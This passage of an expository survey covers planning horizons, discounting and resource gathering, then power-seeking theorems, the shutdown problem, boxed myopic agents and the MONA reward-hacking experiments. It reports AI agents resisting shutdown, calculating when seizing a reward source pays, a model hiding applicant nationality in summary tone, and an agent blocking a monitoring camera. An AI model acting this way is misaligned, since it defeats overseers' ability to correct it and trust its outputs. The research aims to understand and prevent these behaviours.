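Plain overtaking can fail even in finite MDPs, as the example with the two alternating streams showed. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues show that the weaker form can fail there too. Their agent wants to reach a target state, and they compare strategies by the chance of having reached it by each date. Suppose one strategy succeeds with probability 1/2 at every step, while another repeats a cycle of three steps with chances of 0, 7/8 and 0. After one step the first strategy is ahead, by 50% to 0%. After two steps the second is ahead,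 by 87.5% to 75%, and after three they are level. The pattern then repeats with smaller and smaller gaps, so neither stays ahead. In a specially constructed MDP, every strategy has a rival that overtakes it in this strict sense. They also prove that this is unusual among stationary strategies, because with randomly drawn transition probabilities, one stationary strategy overtakes all the others.

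The best policy for a finite problem may still perform poorly in practice. If the stock has a limit of one billion units, the best policy under average overtaking is to add 999,999,999 times before collecting anything. An agent that runs for only a million steps gets nothing, just as it would without a limit.

### What the remedies cost

An agent can settle for a nearly optimal plan, which works well if the possible rewards have a ceiling. Hutter's agent, for example, can decide that 99% of the ceiling is enough and stop at step 100. But someone has to choose the tolerance arbitrarily, because a smaller one would always serve the goal better.

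Where totals can grow without limit, an agent can still aim for a fixed share of the most it could have earned by each date. In the stock example, an agent that adds and collects on alternate steps has at least half of the largest possible total at every date from the second step on, without needing an end date. However, its shortfall grows forever, and other plans still overtake it.

An agent that commits to an end date replaces the endless problem with one that has a solution, but the date may be wrong. If the stock agent commits to a life of 1,001 steps and the task stops at step 500, it gets nothing, because it is still adding to its stock. The commitment must also be binding, since an agent that is free to reconsider at the chosen date will have the same reason to postpone it.

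An end date also brings back the problem of terminal values. A planner with a finite horizon must decide how much capital to leave at the end, as *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* points out. According to the Stanford encyclopedia, justifying any particular amount requires assessing the world after that date.

Bounding the goal removes the incentive to postpone only if the agent can reach the bound, or loses something at every step that it falls short. A ceiling alone is not enough. Hutter's agent has a reward that stays below 1, and it still waits. Ramsey's method meets the second condition. In the simple economy above, with no discounting, replacing the logarithm with a measure of well-being that has an upper limit can produce a best saving rate. The encyclopedia calculates a rate of 67% for one such measure. However, the bound also changes the goal. An agent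 with a reachable ceiling does not care about anything beyond it, and if the ceiling is very high, the agent may spend its whole life working towards it.

Discounting gives the most definite answers. With γ = 0.9, the agent in the stock example stops adding at 9 units. But discounting only works if it outpaces growth. The trustee whose fund grows by 5% a year still waits forever at γ = 0.99, because each year of delay multiplies the discounted value by 1.05 × 0.99, or about 1.04. The trustee spends only if γ is below about 0.952. *Recursive Utility and Optimal* makes the general point that conditions on preferences and on possible growth can't be separated.

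Ramsey refused to discount because it is unfair to later generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model with exhaustible resources in which the best discounted plan lets consumption fall to zero in the long run, while the best undiscounted plan lets it rise indefinitely. If the discount represents a real risk of extinction, it is not unfair, since it only reflects the chance that later generations won't exist. Without such a risk, the discounted plan leaves people in poverty because they live later.

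The economist Tjalling Koopmans thought it foolish to treat any ethical principle as sacrosanct before checking what it implies in different possible economies. An attractive criterion may be useless because it can't identify a best plan. This suggests testing a goal together with the opportunities the agent will have. Weighting all dates equally causes no trouble when the growth available to the agent eventually stops. But when every delay creates a larger opportunity, the agent needs a rule for when to stop waiting, which the goal does not supply.

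## Horizon length and gathering resources

An agent with a longer horizon usually has more reason to gather resources before it uses them. How much more depends on the kind of horizon and how fast the resources grow. With compound growth, a small difference in patience can determine whether an agent gathers nothing or never stops gathering.

### The stock example under each horizon

This table brings together the largest stock that the agent in the stock example builds under each kind of horizon before it only collects.

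| Horizon | No limit on the stock | Limit of 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed end after 11 steps | 6 | 6 |
| Fixed end after 101 steps | 51 | 51 |
| Moving window of 11 steps | 10 | 10 |
| Moving window of 101 steps | 100 | 100 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.99 | 99 | 99 |
| Quadratic weights | no definite answer | 1,000, eventually |
| Long-run average | no definite answer | 1,000, at any date |
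| Overtaking | no definite answer | 1,000, as soon as possible |

In the first six rows, a horizon about ten times as long leads to a stock about ten times as large. An agent with a fixed end builds half as much as one with a moving window of the same length, because the end gets closer while it builds. In the last three rows, only the limit on the stock determines how much the agent gathers.

### Compound growth

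Money in a fund and fish in a lake grow in proportion to the amount already there. To model this, suppose that investing for one step multiplies the stock by a factor g greater than 1, while collecting works as before.

Take an agent with a fixed end, n steps left and a stock of s. If it collects at every step, it earns ns. If it invests once and then collects, it earns (n − 1)gs, which is more if

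n > g/(g − 1)

At 10% growth per step, g is 1.1 and the agent invests until 11 steps are left. With a life of 101 steps, it invests 90 times, which raises its stock from 1 to about 5,313, and then collects that amount 11 times. With a life of 201 steps, it also collects 11 times, but gets about 73 million each time. When the stock grew by one unit at a time, the agent stopped investing about halfway through its life.

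An agent with a moving window always sees the same number of steps ahead. At 10% growth, it collects from the start if its window has 10 steps or fewer. If the window has 12 or more, it invests at every step and never collects anything.

For a discounting agent, collecting from now on is worth s/(1 − γ). Investing once first is worth γgs/(1 − γ). Investing is therefore better if

γg > 1

The comparison does not depend on the size of the stock. If investing is worthwhile once, it is therefore worthwhile at every later step, and the agent faces the trap of the previous section, where delaying is always worthwhile. At 10% growth, an agent with γ = 0.90 never invests, while an agent with γ = 0.92 keeps investing forever.

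The condition γg > 1 is the same as 1/(1 − γ) > g/(g − 1), so all three kinds of horizon share the threshold g/(g − 1). In this table, "horizon" means the number of steps left, the length of the window, or 1/(1 − γ).

| Growth per step | Invest if the horizon is longer than | Invest if γ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101 steps | 0.990 |
| 5% | 21 steps | 0.952 |
| 10% | 11 steps | 0.909 |
| 100% | 2 steps | 0.500 |

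The original stock example follows the same rule. Adding one unit is 100% growth for an agent with one unit, 10% for an agent with ten and 1% for an agent with a hundred. A discounting agent stops gathering once growth is too slow to make up for the delay. When returns diminish, more patience therefore makes the agent gather for somewhat longer, but when they don't, patience determines whether it gathers indefinitely or not at all.

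### A limit on the stock

Real resources stop growing at some point. Suppose the stock grows by 10% per step but can't exceed 1,000 units. After 72 investments the agent has about 956 units, and one more would raise this only to 1,000, a gain of 4.6%. An agent with γ below 0.909 still collects from the start, with one unit. If γ is between 0.909 and about 0.956, the agent stops investing at 956 units, and if γ is higher, it invests until it has 1,000. Once an agent is patient enough to invest, further patience adds less than 5% to what it gathers.

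The limit also stops the agent from postponing collection forever. An agent with a moving window of 101 steps invests 73 times and then starts to collect, because its stock would no longer grow if it waited.

Impatient agents sometimes take more than patient ones, at least at first. Suppose a lake can hold 105 tonnes of fish, and whatever the owner leaves at the end of the year grows by 5%, up to that limit. The owner can catch all 105 tonnes at once or catch 5 tonnes every year forever, which is worth 5/(1 − γ) to an owner with discount factor γ. The yearly catch is worth more only if γ is above 20/21, or about 0.952. A less patient owner does more damage by emptying the lake in the first year, while a more patient one always leaves at least 100 tonnes in it.

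### When owners compete

In an economy, the return on capital depends on how much people have already saved. For example, the tenth machine in a workshop usually adds less than the first. When returns diminish in this way, differences in patience can decide who owns the capital.

In his 1928 paper on saving, Ramsey conjectured that differences in how much people discount the future would divide society into a thrifty class and an improvident one. In 1980 the economist Robert Becker proved a version of this. In his model, households live forever, earn wages and differ in their discount factors. In the long-run steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

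The condition γg > 1 again explains this. A household that saves one more unit has 1 + r units a year later, where r is the interest rate, so here g = 1 + r. If its spending is steady, it gains by saving more when γ(1 + r) is above 1 and by spending some of its savings when it is below 1.

For example, suppose two households have discount factors of 0.97 and 0.95. The more patient one keeps saving as long as the interest rate is above 3.1%, and its saving pushes the rate down to that level. The less patient household would need a rate of 5.3% to hold on to its savings, so it spends them until none are left.

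The model assumes that households can foresee future wages and interest rates, keep the same discount factor forever, and can't borrow against future wages. If wages were uncertain, an impatient household might keep some savings as a buffer. Taxes could also change the result. With a 6% return before tax, both households would be content to hold their capital if the patient one paid 48% tax on additional returns and the impatient one paid 12%.

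Any difference in patience is enough in this model, but the process may be slow. If satisfaction is the logarithm of spending and the interest rate is 3.1%, the less patient household's spending falls by about 2% a year when its discount factor is 0.95, but by only 0.1% when it is 0.969.

### POWER and the discount factor

The agents discussed so far wanted the stock itself or what it could buy. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) ask what an agent would tend to do if we didn't know its goal. They consider many possible ways of assigning rewards to the states of finite MDPs.

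They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve its goal from there, whatever the goal turns out to be. The formula for this measure, which they write as POWER, is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V(s, γ) − R(s) ]

V(s, γ) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get from state s, and R(s) is the reward in s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. E is the average over the possible reward functions. The factor in front turns the discounted total into a weighted average reward per step, which makes values for different discount factors comparable.

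Three states illustrate the measure. In a dead end, the agent can't go anywhere. In a "there-and-back" state, it can stay or visit a neighbouring state, but it must return at once. In a "free choice" state, it can stay or move to a neighbour and remain there. If each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, the formulas in the paper give these values.

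| State | γ close to 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| There-and-back | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Free choice | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The average of one random reward is ½, and the average of the better of two is 2/3. An agent that cares only about the next step does as well in the there-and-back state as in the free-choice state, since it can reach the better of two states from either. A more patient agent also cares about having to return, so the there-and-back state gives it less power. Patience doesn't raise the power of every state, but here it widens the gap between a lasting choice and a temporary one.

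### When keeping options open becomes likely

Turner and colleagues also measure how often an action is optimal across the possible reward functions. If the discount factor γ is 0, the agent moves to whichever neighbouring state has the highest reward. When rewards are independent and identically distributed, each neighbour is equally likely to be that state, however many options lie beyond it, so the agent has no tendency to keep its options open.

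A simple fork shows how the tendency grows with patience. On the left is a state that the agent can never leave. On the right is a passage that takes d steps, followed by a choice of ten rooms, and the agent can stay in any one of them forever. Suppose all the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, as before. The rewards in the passage average ½ and the best of the ten rooms averages 10/11, so the probability that going right is optimal is

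½(1 − γᵈ) + (10/11)γᵈ

| γ | Rooms after 1 step | Rooms after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 70.5% | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 86.8% | 64.3% |
| 0.99 | 90.5% | 87.0% |

An agent with γ = 0.5 has a clear tendency to go right if the rooms are close, and almost none if they are ten steps away. Short-sighted agents can therefore seek power, but mainly power they can use soon. For example, a state next to two rooms has a POWER of 2/3 at any γ. A state with a one-step passage to four rooms has a POWER of 0.5 + 0.3γ, which exceeds 2/3 only if γ is above about 0.56.

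A very patient agent may have little reason to move to another state if it can easily move between the two. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.01. For patient agents, differences in power therefore come mostly from steps that are hard to reverse.

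### What the theorems prove

The main theorems compare all the ways to distribute a given set of rewards among the states, and don't require independent random rewards. Suppose the futures available on the right of a fork include a copy of those on the left, with different states in the same roles. If some distribution makes going left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes going right better. Each distribution that favours going left therefore has its own counterpart that favours going right, so going right is better under at least as many distributions as going left.

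Under suitable conditions on the fork, this holds for every discount factor from 0 to 1. However, the two sets of futures must match step by step, and in real environments they rarely match exactly.

For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, only the states it visits in the long run have to match, because other states don't affect the average. Turner and colleagues prove that if such an agent can choose among several states in which it could stay forever, then for any one of them, most reward functions lead the agent to end up somewhere else. Shutdown is one of these states, and the agent can't leave it to reach another, so the agent tends to avoid it altogether.

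Their example is Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a final "game over" state. A player who stays alive can reach thousands of other long-run patterns, so most reward functions favour survival, even though most are unrelated to the game's usual score.

The results about POWER carry over from the average-reward case to discount factors close enough to 1. The paper leaves open whether the results about how often an action is optimal do too. An action that leads to higher POWER is also not always more likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. This can happen because POWER averages how well the agent can do across goals, and a minority of goals can make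 that average high.

Turner and colleagues conjecture from these results that agents with γ close to 1 tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. They haven't proved this, and their theorems about keeping options open don't imply it.

Suppose an agent can raise its stock one unit at a time from 1 to 1,000, can stay at any level and can never go back down. If the long-run reward at each level is random, the agent leaves the first level 99.9% of the time, which is consistent with the theorem about average reward. But it is equally likely to stop at any level, so its final stock averages about 500, and it reaches 1,000 only 0.1% of the time.

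The result is similar if the agent values the stock only as a means. If each unit gives access to one more outcome and the agent wants one outcome above all others, it gathers until it can reach that outcome and then stops. Unlimited gathering requires a further reason why more is always better, such as a goal that can never be fully met or a threat that more resources would reduce.

The theorems also assume a finite environment, an agent that can see the full state and an exactly optimal policy. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) relaxes the last assumption by extending the results to a wide range of decision procedures. It also shows that the share of goals that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. The thesis proposes penalising an agent for changes in its ability to do other tasks, which targets its power directly instead of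 its patience.

### Patience and shutdown

An agent can use its resources only while it is running, so patience also affects how much it would give up to avoid being switched off. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) considers how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is difficult and concludes that "patience trades off against shutdownability".

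*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the six assumptions behind the theorem for an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. The assumptions include that the agent plans by backward induction, prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and has a preference between two options that doesn't depend on what else is available. The agent must also care only about the results, and be indifferent to whether it has interfered with the button.

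If these assumptions hold, the agent tries to prevent the button press when it prefers the outcome in which it keeps running, and tries to cause the press when it prefers the outcome in which it shuts down. It does so whenever it can change the chance of a press without giving anything up.

Patience matters when interfering has a cost. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step while it runs and nothing after shutdown. Ten steps from now, someone will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can pay a cost now to reduce this probability to 0.1. Staying on from that date is worth γ¹⁰/(1 − γ), so the agent is willing to pay up to

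0.4 × γ¹⁰/(1 − γ)

This is 0.0008 for γ = 0.5, about 1.4 for γ = 0.9, 36 for γ = 0.99 and 396 for γ = 0.999. An agent whose fixed horizon ends within those ten steps would give up nothing.

An obvious remedy is to make the agent dislike interfering with the button, which violates the assumption of indifference. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* notes that some natural responses to the theorem do this, while others are compatible with the assumption. Thornley doubts this remedy because he thinks it would be hard, with present methods, to establish that the dislike was strong enough and covered every form of interference.

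In the example, a penalty equivalent to a loss of 50 would stop the agent with γ = 0.99, but not the one with γ = 0.999. Designers could make the penalty larger, but to choose its size they would need to know how patient the agent is and how much reward it expects. Making the agent less patient could also make it less useful, since many useful tasks require accepting a loss now for a larger benefit later.

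The argument doesn't show that every patient agent resists shutdown. An agent that wants to deliver one parcel has little reason to keep running after the delivery. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* relies on a separate claim to apply the argument to actual agents, that many of them would plausibly expect to do more good by staying on.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Many arguments about AI risk rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something may be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and might fail. Similarly, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible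 would be irrational to gather resources first.

Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources at little cost. Gallow answers that this reply already assumes something about the agent's desires, because a cost is whatever the agent doesn't want.

He tests the idea on an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single decision between two options, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the options are. It may care about how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself, so it is as likely to dislike gathering resources as to like it. Over a series of decisions, however, it is more likely to make choices that lead to more choices later, and in many cases it is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them. He also finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance.

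The bias towards more choices is easiest to see in a game where, each day, the agent either takes that day's prize and ends the game or waits for the next day's prize. If the game lasts five days and the agent's preferences among the prizes are random, it has an 80% chance of waiting on the first day, because four of the five prizes come later.

This assumes that delay does not reduce a prize's value. If each prize has an independent random value between 0 and 1 and each day of delay multiplies its value by γ, the probability of waiting falls to 63% at γ = 0.9 and to 27% at γ = 0.5. A short enough horizon therefore reverses the bias.

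More choices don't always mean more safety or more resources. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires is likely to play. Gallow finds no bias towards gathering resources as such, and concludes that the biases he does find at best weakly support the claim that superintelligent AI would probably lead to catastrophe.

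In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first position. If the larger range extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the first position.

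Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its value trivial, because anything useful that has no downside is worth having. Tarsney replies that his results go further, since an agent will also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that extends its range in every direction. The results also cover survival, at least roughly, because an agent that is still running can usually get the same outcome as a dead one by doing nothing. The link to resources is weaker, because it assumes that resources help with any goal.

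When a choice opens some possibilities and closes others, as most do in practice, no ranking by power alone can predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. Tarsney proves this with two positions, each with ten possible outcomes. In one, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, and each of the others then has a probability of 1/12.

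An agent that dislikes only one outcome can be sure to avoid it in the first position but has a 1/12 chance of getting it in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome has a 1/9 chance of getting it in the first position and a 1/4 chance in the second. The more attractive position therefore depends on how many of the outcomes the agent likes.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to Turner and colleagues. It argues that knowing what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its goals reveals little about how it will behave with the goals it has. The objection has force because designers don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

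Other critics question particular steps in the argument. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, whereas Gallow finds at least a bias toward preserving them. Goal preservation matters for long horizons because gathering resources for the distant future serves an agent's present goal only if the agent still has that goal when it uses them.

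*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that arguments about gathering resources need an account of what it means to promote a goal. This could mean making success more likely or making it come sooner, and an agent that cares about speed will usually spend less time gathering them.

Tarsney thinks the case for power-seeking is strongest for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with such power. If AI agents instead live among many others of similar strength, as people do now, seeking power may be risky and may close off options they value, and the theory then predicts little.

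His model has no discount factor, but a discounting agent treats a delay like a risk of getting nothing. An agent that would accept a 10% risk of getting nothing in exchange for near-absolute power would also wait for that power. It would wait up to one step with γ = 0.9, 10 steps with γ = 0.99, and 105 steps with γ = 0.999.

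## Short horizons and myopic behaviour

A longer horizon usually gives an agent more reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, so designers might hope to discourage both by giving it a short one. Researchers call such agents myopic, a term that covers several designs. How much each design limits an agent's conduct depends on what the agent can do before its horizon ends.

### Three kinds of short-sightedness

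A one-step agent takes the action with the largest immediate reward, as if its discount factor γ were 0. An episodic agent counts every reward until its episode ends and none after that. A shallow planner's objective includes later outcomes, but it can search only a few steps ahead.

In an 11-step run of the stock example, the one-step agent never adds a unit because adding yields no immediate reward. It earns 11. The episodic agent adds five times and earns 36. A shallow planner that searches three steps and has no estimate of later rewards adds once, then collects 2 at every remaining step and earns 20.

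Designers can easily make the shallow planner build more by assigning a value to each unit in stock at the end of its search. With a value of 97 per unit, it builds 99 units if it runs long enough, as many as an agent with γ = 0.99, although it still searches only three steps. The same is true of a planner whose designers shortened its search because its model is inaccurate.

The other two agents place no value on anything beyond their horizons. This makes the one-step agent nearly useless for long tasks, since it won't take a preparatory step unless that step is itself rewarded. The episodic agent can carry out any plan that yields its reward before the episode ends, so it is the better candidate for a system that is both capable and modest.

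### An agent confined to its episode

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an episodic agent that would have no reason to seek power in the outside world. They want to avoid the danger that a very capable agent could get the most reward by seizing control of whatever delivers it and stopping anyone who might interfere.

Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, with a reward of 0 for any steps left, and only then can the operator leave. The argument that this agent is unambitious needs five premises:

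1. The agent chooses its actions only to raise its reward in the current episode.
2. Its actions can't affect the outside world while the door is closed.
3. The door opens only after the operator has given all of the episode's rewards.
4. Nothing that happens later can change those rewards.
5. The agent's own model of the world agrees with the previous three premises.

If all five hold, power in the outside world has no value to the agent, even if it knows how to get it. The agent may still want influence inside the room. For example, it has a reason to keep the operator from leaving early, because it would lose the remaining rewards if the operator left.

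The first premise is true by definition, since the algorithm maximises exactly this quantity. The second and third depend on the room. The last two are harder to guarantee, and Cohen and colleagues discuss both. An agent might suspect that its real reward is the number in the computer's memory, and try to persuade the operator to start something outside the room that would later alter that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent can't learn from past experience whether this would work.

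Their solution makes the agent favour models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that uses ℓ memory cells for this gets a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. Memory used between episodes carries no penalty, so a model can wait until then to work out what happened outside. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to simulate those events during the episode, which should take more memory.

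That last step is an assumption. If it holds, Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability approaching 1 as β approaches 0, the agent ends up using only models in which it can't raise its current reward through the outside world. To support the assumption, they looked at agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard and found that memory use increased with environment size. This supports the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it is far from establishing the specific comparison the proof needs.

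The theorem also shows only that the agent's models eventually become safe. It gives no date by which this happens, so an early version of the agent could act on an unsafe model. No one could run the algorithm either, because it has to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), which extends the work, expresses the hope that designers can carry the safety features over to practical systems.

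BoMAI can still be competent when confined to an episode. It sometimes lets a human mentor choose the actions for a whole episode, and does so more often when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor. Cohen and colleagues prove that these episodes become rare and that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, though they expect it to do much better than the mentor.

However, the agent earns its reward by convincing the operator, and a convincing answer may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can find the mistakes and become better judges. For example, the operator can use the next episode to ask for the best argument against the last proposal. This works if people find the mistakes before doing something irreversible. If an operator leaves the room with a persuasive but faulty design for a chemical plant, building it can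 cause great harm that the agent did not aim at but had no reason to avoid.

### What an agent can do before its horizon ends

Without the sealed room, the end of the episode protects people only if seizing control takes too long to be worthwhile. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 per step by doing its task in an episode of n steps. It could instead spend k steps taking over the source of its reward, earn nothing during that time, and then receive 1 per step. The takeover pays if

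n − k > 0.6n, or k < 0.4n

In a 100-step episode, the strategy benefits the agent if it takes fewer than 40 steps. A more capable agent may need fewer steps, so an episode length that is safe for one agent may be too long for its successor. A room that keeps the outside world out of reach for the whole episode removes this dependence on speed.

Resources can also accumulate from one episode to the next, even if the agent never plans beyond the current one. The next table shows an agent in the stock example over episodes of 11 steps. The agent keeps its stock between episodes, and when two plans tie, it chooses the one with fewer additions.

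| Episode | Stock at start | Stock at end | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 36 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 72 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 90 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 110 |

The agent ends up with 10 units, as many as an agent with an 11-step moving window, although in each episode it built only what it could use before that episode ended.

Compound growth has no such ceiling. If investing raises the stock by 10% per step and episodes last 20 steps, the agent invests nine times in each episode and then collects. After ten episodes, its stock has grown from 1 to about 5,313, and it keeps growing in later episodes. An observer who saw only the growth might mistake this for a long-term strategy. Resetting the stock after each episode would stop the growth across episodes, but making the agent care even less about later episodes would have no effect.

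### Horizon and influence on preferences

An AI system that serves people can also change what they want. The three-step puzzle about staying or going in the first section came from a study of this kind of influence by Carroll and colleagues. Earlier researchers disagreed about how such influence depends on the planning horizon. Krueger and colleagues argued in 2020 for keeping systems myopic to avoid it, while others found cases where even a one-step system has an incentive to influence people, or where a longer horizon removes that incentive.

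Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of a longer horizon. It makes more kinds of influence possible, since a system that learns from five-step stretches can't learn a ten-step scheme. It also leaves more time for the gains from influence to make up for the losses. But it can reveal long-term damage that a short-sighted system would overlook.

They illustrate the second effect with Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at 100. Suppose the system maximises the sum of these ratings over H steps and doing nothing is worth 0. Influencing Bob is then worth

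−100 + 100(H − 1)

which is negative for one step, zero for two and positive from three steps on.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for finite problems without chance events, in which a person's preferences can change once, permanently. If the best average rating after the change is higher than the best average without it, causing the change is optimal when the horizon is long enough. The total loss in ratings from causing the change is finite, so even a small gain per step eventually outweighs it.

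Clickbait shows the opposite pattern. Suppose a good article earns a rating of 1 and clickbait earns 1.5, but after one piece of clickbait the user loses trust and rates everything at 0.5. A one-step system chooses clickbait and earns 6 over ten visits, while good articles would have earned 10. A system with a two-step moving window compares 1.5 + 0.5 for clickbait now with 1 + 1.5 for a good article now and clickbait next, so it shows the good article. Because it makes the same comparison at every visit, it never shows clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

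Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence. Much depends on whose judgement counts. If the system is rewarded according to the rating Bob gives after he has changed, influencing him is optimal even with a horizon of one step. They compare this to the common practice of training language models on people's ratings of finished responses, which can reward flattery or hiding information. The comparison involves simplifications, but it shows that one-step training has a weakness, because a single response can influence the person who rates it.

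Judging every step by Bob's original preferences also has a drawback. If he is a believer at the start, the system will keep him one, even if he later changes his mind.

### One-step training with far-sighted approval

A one-step agent that ignores the future is safe from long schemes but can't do much. In their work on training AI agents, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the safety and recover some of the usefulness. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent learns to maximise only

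immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The foresight comes from the overseer, and the agent never learns from what its action led to several steps later.

The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through conduct the designers would not want. It is multi-step if at least two of the steps are necessary for the high reward. For example, a program might disable an alarm and later take something the alarm was protecting.

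Approval plays the same mathematical role as the estimate at the end of a planner's search, and Farquhar and colleagues prove the corresponding guarantees. The one-step agent acts optimally if approval equals the true optimal values, and it does at least as well as an expert if approval equals the values of the expert's policy. They also show that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current action, for instance by making a bad plan look good.

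"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, which passes later rewards back to earlier actions. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far back they passed them.

**Writing tests and code.** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list that was already in order and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less of the measured reward but wrote better code, as judged by separate tests. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

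The same model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent averaged about 0.4, and the ordinary agent averaged more.

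The ordinary agent had learned to hide each applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same facts more negatively for some applicants. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, whereas the MONA agent's hardly moved. In one run they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still encoded nationality in the tone. The penalty for mentioning it therefore did not cause the hiding.

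In a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, but the agent can block the camera's view with a box and score twice. Each score adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so a second score outweighs the penalty for the extra steps, since an episode lasts at most 50 steps. As the researchers lengthened the optimisation horizon from one step towards the full episode, the agent blocked the camera more often.

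Approval from an ideal policy let the one-step agent do the task properly. With random errors in the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to succeed, but even with large errors some horizons gave good performance without hacking. The range of such horizons grew when blocking the camera took more boxes. But outside a grid world, designers don't know how many steps the easiest hack takes.

MONA can also remove a habit that an agent already has. In another test in this grid world, an agent that had always blocked the camera learned to push in a single box instead after MONA training.

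These are small demonstrations in settings built to produce multi-step hacking, and the two that use language models last only two steps. In another environment, two agents could collude in a series of auctions, but the result was unclear because ordinary training didn't produce stable collusion either.

### Limits and costs of approval

Approval stops working as a safeguard if it depends on the outcome of the agent's action. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used the result as approval. The agent soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of the summary, and nationality affected the decisions again.

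A very good forecaster can cause the same problem. Suppose the overseer uses a prediction market to estimate how well each summary will do. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was promising. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the final result and bases approval on it has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

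MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps small enough to evaluate accurately, but accurate evaluation gets harder as agents become more capable.

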